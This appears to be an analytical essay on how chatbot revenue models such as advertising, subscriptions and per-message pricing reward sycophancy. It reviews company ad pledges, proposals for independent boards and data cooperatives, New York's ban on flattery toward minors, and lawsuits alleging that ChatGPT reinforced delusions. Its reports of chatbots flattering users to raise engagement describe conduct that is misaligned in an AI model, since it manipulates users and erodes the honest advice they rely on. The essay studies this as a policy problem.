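Users would quickly notice a sponsored link but would be less likely to notice payments from sellers, especially if Claude begins to handle purchases from start to finish, as Anthropic hopes. The pledge says that users, not advertisers, should initiate any dealings with other companies, but it doesn't mention commissions. An auditor could check whether Claude recommends a shop more often after the shop signs a commercial agreement with Anthropic.

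A large advertising business would show up in a company's financial accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing shows no advertising model. The filing also shows that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, so its pledge not to run ads could become costly if other revenue slows. Anthropic has left open the option of dropping the pledge, promising only to explain its reasons if it does.

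Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing sponsored answers beneath its chatbot's responses in 2024 and started to phase them out in late 2025. An executive said the ads had made users question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine*. The company now describes itself as being in the "accuracy business" and relies on plans costing $20 to $200 a month.

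Trust probably wasn't the only reason Perplexity withdrew its ads. EMARKETER reports that the executive in charge of them left within nine months, and that the company stopped accepting new advertisers while it was struggling to make money from AI search. The withdrawal isn't a firm promise either. Executives have no plans for more ads, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*, but TechRound notes that the company could revisit the idea. If Perplexity brought back sponsored answers and labelled them, they would be easy to spot.

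If the executive's account is right, reputation worked against Perplexity's ads because people could see them, whereas flattery isn't labeled. Even visible ads may not drive people away. In an Ipsos survey cited by EMARKETER, 63% of US adults said ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. Yet 83% of people in a Forrester survey said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous*.

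A company that sells ads could separate its advertising staff from the people who train its models, as newspapers have traditionally separated ad sales from reporters. This would make it harder for a sponsor to influence answers, which OpenAI says its ads don't do. It would do less to reduce flattery, because the model team may still have to increase daily visits, which bring in ad revenue.

Investigators could look for a breach in the company's internal records. They could check whether managers saw ad clicks or ad income in A/B test results before releasing a model, whether the reward signal included advertising data, and whether bonuses depended on ad sales. Users would not see any of this evidence.

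A company that limits addictive features on its own may lose users' time to less scrupulous competitors. Ichihashi and Kim find that if these features are costly enough to develop, all the companies would earn more by agreeing on a limit. Each would still be tempted to exceed it secretly, so someone outside the companies would also need to measure whether they comply.

### Zoë Hitzig's alternatives

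When Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its ads, she rejected the idea that the only options were expensive subscriptions and manipulative advertising. In an essay that DT Next reprinted, she proposed three ways to keep chatbots widely available while limiting the incentive to exploit users' data.

Her first proposal is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work people used to do, such as writing property listings. The money would pay for free or cheap access for everyone else. US telephone companies similarly pay into a fund that keeps phone service affordable in rural areas.

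The size of the surcharge would depend on the cost of each message. Suppose 950 million ChatGPT users who don't subscribe each send 100 messages a month. At 1 cent a message, serving them would cost OpenAI $11.4 billion a year. If businesses supply half of its roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue, the surcharge would have to be about 46% to cover that, and many businesses would move to a competitor that didn't charge it. At a twentieth of a cent a message, a surcharge of 2.3% would be enough.

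A surcharge could replace the money from ads, but OpenAI would still profit from flattering free users into subscribing. Its accounts could show whether it had spent the surcharge revenue on free access, but not whether it had made the free chatbot more flattering.

Hitzig's second proposal accepts advertising but adds a board of independent experts and users' representatives. The board would have binding authority over which conversations OpenAI could use to target ads, which policy changes count as significant, and what the company tells users. It could stop OpenAI from using a conversation about divorce to choose ads. To stop the release of a more flattering model, it would also need the power to see test results and block releases.

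If the board published its decisions, outsiders could see whether the company obeyed them, but that might not be enough to make it obey. Hitzig cites Meta's Oversight Board as a partial precedent. Its rulings on content moderation bind the company, though she acknowledges criticism of its effectiveness. Gizmodo says that Meta has routinely ignored the Oversight Board. Hitzig also recalls that Facebook once promised users a vote on policy changes and later ended the votes. Facebook kept its users even though they could see it had dropped the promise.

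Her third proposal would put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Her example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that holds its members' health data in encrypted form. Each member can accept or refuse each request from researchers for access. Members also vote on the cooperative's policies and elect an ethics board to vet the requests.

A similar cooperative could let a chatbot remember someone's allergies when planning meals but refuse to share their money worries with advertisers. Access records would reveal a breach if every request had to go through the cooperative and the company couldn't keep its own copy. But the chatbot would still see the current conversation, which is often enough for it to flatter them.

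### Access for people who can't subscribe

Advertising also funds chatbot access for people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig accepts this argument and notes that the most expensive ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude plans cost $200 to $250 a month when she wrote. A pledge to avoid ads may protect existing customers while leaving poorer people with a worse chatbot or none.

In Ji and colleagues' model of a company with no competitors, a company without ads may refuse to serve people who would pay something, because a good cheap plan would tempt customers away from the expensive one. If how much people value quality is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the company offers nothing useful to the half who value it least. Ad revenue can make it profitable to serve some of them. People who get useful service only because of ads gain, but those on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans are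 worse off than under subscriptions alone.

Access may depend less on ads than the model implies, because the model leaves out companies' hope that free users will subscribe later. ChatGPT had a free tier for more than three years before it carried ads. Anthropic also offers a free version of Claude, discounts for nonprofits and training for teachers, and says it may introduce cheaper plans.

At OpenAI's holiday peak, ads brought in about 25 cents a month per weekly user. That would pay for 25 messages at a cent each, or 500 at a twentieth of a cent. Advertising can therefore already fund a lot of chat on a small model, but not much on a better one.

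The need to fund access doesn't justify every kind of advertising. In some versions of Ji and colleagues' model, users as a group do best with a moderate limit on ads. Unlimited ads make the service less useful, while a complete ban removes money that would have paid for better answers. In the model, ads reduce the value of an answer, for example by favouring a sponsor or making people reluctant to share information, but flattery isn't represented separately. A company could therefore set the best limit on ads and still choose the more flattering of two chatbots because it brings free users back more often.

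## Which laws and taxes could change the incentive?

Anthropic can drop its promise to keep Claude free of ads as long as it explains why, but it couldn't avoid a law so easily. Legislators could ban or tax a source of revenue, forbid certain behaviour, force companies to disclose what they know, or make them pay for the harm they cause. US legislators have mostly forbidden certain behaviour, mainly to protect children.

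### Banning ads to children

The *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Edward Markey, would stop companies from advertising through a chatbot to anyone they know to be under 18. It would also ban recommendations materially affected by the company's financial ties to a seller, so a shopping assistant couldn't steer a teenager towards a sponsor for a commission.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously passed Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act on 5 August 2026, according to his office's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). If both chambers don't approve the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicts a clash with a package of child-safety bills that the House has already passed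 and that several senators call "toothless".

The advertising ban would change little at OpenAI, which already says it doesn't show ads to people it believes are under 18. The ban would make that promise a legal duty, but it wouldn't affect subscriptions, in-app purchases or usage-based pricing. In the example from earlier sections, a teenager who sends 600 free messages a month costs the company $6 and, without ads, brings in no revenue. The company can then limit free messages or try to turn the teenager into a subscriber worth $140, and flattery might help persuade the teenager to subscribe.

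The bill's design rules would apply however a company earns its money. They would ban rewards based on how often or how long a minor uses a chatbot, such as the coins that some companion apps give for opening the app each day. They would also ban any "solicitation of engagement", which might cover a companion that responds to a goodbye by hinting that it has more to say. Companies couldn't train models on minors' personal data except to find and fix risks, so they would probably have to leave teenagers' thumbs-up ratings out of the reward signal.

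None of these rules mentions flattery. The committee also weakened the bill and removed people's right to sue under it, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a statement from EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill.

A second proposal, COPPA 2.0, would update the 1998 law on children's online privacy and ban ads aimed at individual children and teenagers. The two chambers of Congress passed different versions in March and June 2026 and must still agree on one, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights*. Ads matched only to the topic of the current conversation might remain legal.

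### Taxing ad revenue

A tax on digital advertising would also affect chatbots that serve adults. Acemoglu and colleagues model a market with naive and sophisticated users and find that taxing a fixed share of ad revenue can leave consumers better off. They don't recommend eliminating advertising through taxes, because ads also tell people about products that suit them. In the model, the best outcome a government could realistically achieve includes some advertising, and it requires subsidies and a tax that isn't simply a fixed share of revenue.

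Maryland introduced a digital advertising tax in 2022, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue. For the example user, who brings in 2 cents of view-based ad revenue per message and costs 1 cent per message to answer, a 10% tax would cut the profit per message from 1 cent to 0.8 cents. Flattery that adds 100 messages a month and lowers churn from 10% to 8% would then raise this user's value from $48 to $70, instead of from $60 to $87.50. The company would gain fewer dollars, but the increase is 46% either way. Extra messages would stay profitable until the tax took half of all ad revenue, or 97.5% if a message cost only a twentieth of a cent.

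A tax whose rate rises with revenue per user could remove the reward for extra messages at a lower overall cost. Suppose the first $6 of monthly ad revenue from each user is tax-free and the government takes 60% of the rest. The example user would still bring in a profit of $2.40 a month, but 100 extra messages would lose the company 20 cents. The company would still gain if flattery kept the user for longer. If it replaced its ads with a charge of 3 cents a message, it would pay no advertising tax.

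### Capping the number of ads

A government could instead limit how many ads a chatbot shows. European Union law limits television advertising spots to 20% of the daytime and evening schedules. Ji and colleagues model how a similar cap might affect a chatbot company that has no competitors and sells several plans. Users differ in how much they value quality, on a scale v from 0 to 1. The company can't observe v, so it has to design plans that lead users to sort themselves by the plan they choose.

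Without ads, the company limits its cheap plans to stop premium subscribers from downgrading. The most profitable menu gives each user a quality of 2v − 1, or nothing if v is below 0.5. A user with v = 0.75 gets half the quality of the best plan.

Advertising gives the company a reason to serve the bottom half, because ads earn more beside better answers. A model that understands a request well can, for example, match an ad to it more closely. The company shows these users as many ads as it can, and supplies:

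quality = (2v − 1)(1 − d) + m

or nothing if that is negative. Here d is the share of an answer's usefulness that full advertising destroys, and m is the ad income from each unit of quality. If d is 0.9 and m is 0.5, someone at 0.25 gets a quality of 0.45 instead of nothing, although the ads then spoil most of it.

People on the middle plans see fewer ads, but those ads still make the service less useful, so these users will pay less for improvements. The company therefore gives them lower quality than it would without ads, which makes downgrading to a middle plan less attractive and lets the company raise the ad-free price.

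The table applies the model's formulas to one case from Ji and colleagues, using their values of d and m. It sets the price of the best ad-free plan under a ban at $20. Consumer surplus is what the service is worth to users beyond what they pay.

| Policy | Quality supplied to someone at 0.25 | Quality left after ads | Price of the best ad-free plan | Consumer surplus (ban = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
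| Complete ban | 0 | 0 | $20.00 | 100 |
| Cap at 78% of full advertising | 0.24 | 0.07 | $21.20 | 118 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.045 | $22.30 | 76 |

A cap on advertising gives low-value users more useful service than unlimited advertising, even though the company supplies lower quality. It also makes the cheaper plans better alternatives, so the company has to lower the price of its ad-free plan. A ban on advertising lowers that price the most but leaves the bottom half of users with no service.

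This case assumes that full advertising destroys 90% of an answer's usefulness, which is probably far more than a labelled ad below the text would. If ads do less damage and some users still get nothing useful, a slightly tighter limit makes consumers worse off overall. In the 90% case, a very strict limit is also worse than a ban, because it removes most of the funding for free service while ads still make answers on the middle plans less useful.

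A cap's effect on flattery would depend on whether regulators limit ads per message or per day, which the model doesn't address. If they allow one ad for every eight messages, a user who chats longer sees more ads, so flattery that prolongs the chat still earns money. If they allow ten ads a day, any messages a user sends after seeing the tenth add to the company's costs but not its revenue, as under a flat subscription.

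### Banning flattery itself

New York has gone further with the State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), which bars companies from offering minors a dozen "unsafe" features, including outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

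The law covers companion apps and general assistants such as ChatGPT, and it applies whether a company sells ads, subscriptions or tokens. It exempts systems that businesses use internally and chatbots that can discuss only customer service, research or technical help.

It may also affect adults. Before offering the banned features to anyone in New York, a company must use an approved method to establish that the person isn't a minor, and can't simply take their word for it. Some companies may find it easier to reduce flattery for everyone than to check everyone's age.

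The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus any profits from it. In the earlier example, flattery that lowered a subscriber's churn from 10% to 8% was worth $35, so one maximum penalty would cancel the gain from about 700 subscribers. But these conversations are private, and the penalties will deter companies only if the attorney general can find violations.

New York also bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor revealed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, and the Youth AI Privacy Act has a similar limit. This could reduce sycophancy indirectly, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile of the user. The clause on engagement is weaker because it bans outputs that maximise engagement only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could still train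 for engagement within those guardrails.

Of the four US measures in the table, only the new New York law names flattery.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Flattery | Rewards for frequent use | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S. 9051-B | Takes effect in January 2027 | Banned for minors | Not mentioned | Not named, but simulated relationships banned for minors |
| New York's earlier companion law | In force since November 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
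| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Passed by a Senate committee | Not mentioned | Banned for minors | Named as a risk in the bill's findings |

New York's earlier law requires companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they are talking to an AI, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. California's SB 243 has similar rules on suicide, and also requires apps to suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a companion more, but legislators removed that clause. Reminders may shorten some conversations, which costs a company little if users pay a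 flat fee, but a companion can still flatter people between reminders.

California added to these rules in September 2026. Companies must now assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new laws also limit chatbot sessions. A session limit reduces the revenue from a long chat under advertising or usage-based pricing, but it may save the company money under a flat fee.

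In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would bar companies from designing a service to replace people's social contact or to make them addicted or dependent. Companies would also have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. A ban based on design aims would apply to every revenue model, but regulators would need a company's internal records to prove its aims.

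The European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025, but only if it materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Manipulating a person into stopping essential medication might meet that test, but overpraising their poems would not. The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces more generally, so it could affect companion apps that don't meet the AI Act's threshold for harm.

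### Making companies disclose their tests

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC asked about safety testing, age restrictions and the use of personal information, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. It also asked how the companies monetise engagement. The orders are part of a study, so they don't require any company to change its product. But the seven companies earn money in different ways, and their answers could provide some of the comparisons between revenue models that outside researchers lack.

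Georgetown Law's list of questions suggests what a permanent disclosure rule could cover. The questions include whether a company will publish its sycophancy tests before each release, and whether it decided how much a chatbot remembers partly to make people more willing to pay. Companies don't have to answer, but a legislature could require them to answer some of the questions.

A law could require a company to report how often each candidate model sides with users who are in the wrong, the model's monthly churn, and which model it released. Regulators could then see what the company stood to gain from flattery. Suppose one model sides with these users in 30% of test quarrels and has churn of 10%, while another does so in 45% and has churn of 9.3%. On the $20 plan from earlier sections, the second model is worth about $10 more per subscriber. Companies that rely on advertising or usage fees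 would report ad income or token sales instead of churn.

A company that must publish the results of its sycophancy tests may stop running them, so the rule would have to require the tests. It would also need to cover small groups of users, because averages can hide flattery that a model directs only at the people who reward it.

Employees can reveal what official reports leave out. The U.S. Senate bill would protect workers who report violations of it, but it doesn't ban flattery, so it might not protect someone who reports only that a model is too flattering. For the same reason, it might not have protected the OpenAI staff who objected to the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

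### Making companies pay for harm

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned that some might break state law. They asked the companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. The letter created no new duties, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer-protection laws.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then abused it by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for different ages, parental controls and break reminders. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

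Such cases can be expensive. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A settlement of that size would cost OpenAI about $360 for each of its 50 million subscribers, or ten times the $35 that lower churn adds in the example.

People who bring product-liability suits over chatbots argue that a defective design injured them. The company's revenue model doesn't affect whether it is liable, though evidence that it kept a harmful feature to reduce churn could strengthen the case. It is harder to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. A family may have a record of the messages a teenager exchanged with a companion chatbot before a suicide, but someone who borrowed against their house after a chatbot praised their restaurant plan would have to show that they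 wouldn't have done so anyway. A person who has gradually stopped trusting their own judgement may have no injury that a court would recognise. Liability therefore gives companies much more reason to prevent the most dangerous conversations than to reduce everyday flattery.

A duty of loyalty would apply earlier. Lawyers and trustees already have to put the interests of the people they serve before their own, and the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a similar duty for companies that people trust with their data. A 2022 federal privacy bill included a section called "Duty of Loyalty," but Congress never passed the bill.

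If the duty of loyalty covered a chatbot's advice, a company would break it by releasing a more flattering model to keep more users when it knew that another model gave better advice. This would apply under any revenue model, and a court could examine the company's decision without classifying every compliment. But the company could reply that users preferred the model it released. Judges would then have to decide whether loyalty means giving people what they choose or what they would want on reflection.

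### The main objections

Any ban on sycophancy has to separate it from deserved praise and ordinary kindness. If a chatbot praises the shading in a 15-year-old's drawing, whether that is flattery depends on how good the shading is. New York's law doesn't define sycophancy. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where normal responsiveness ends and illegal behaviour begins.

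The New York attorney general can write regulations, and could use them to define sycophancy with a test. The test would present the same quarrels from each person's point of view and measure how often the chatbot sides with whoever is asking. It would work better for disputes than for compliments.

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it difficult for governments to restrict speech because of its content. A ban on flattery would be such a restriction if a chatbot's output counts as speech, which isn't settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, to hold that its output was protected speech. Limits on ads, coins or session length raise the First Amendment problem less directly because they don't depend on the opinion a chatbot expresses.

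Age checks raise another free-speech problem. Federal courts have struck down similar child-safety laws with mandatory age checks, according to supporters of Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act cited in SAN's *The privacy paradox*. The bill avoids a mandate by applying only when a company knows that a user is a minor, but New York's law relies on age checks. In *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Daly (2026) argues that even Markey's bill would lead companies to collect more data, since they might ask everyone for identity documents or face scans to find out who is a child. The foundation would rather give all users, including adults, the same privacy protections.

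Strict rules could also leave some people without a useful chatbot. The Business Council of New York State argued that the state's bill, as then drafted, would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. A company might block teenagers if it can't be sure that its model never flatters them, and is more likely to do so if they bring in little money. An advertising ban combined with heavy penalties could therefore reduce access more than either would alone.

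Finally, a company that loses one source of revenue can switch to another that also rewards flattery. In the examples from earlier sections, flattery that added 100 messages a month and lowered churn from 10% to 8% was worth $27.50 per user under view-based advertising, $22.50 on a $20 subscription, and $55 at 3 cents a message. An advertising ban would therefore reduce the reward by $5 per user if the company switched to subscriptions, but double it if the company switched to charging by the message.
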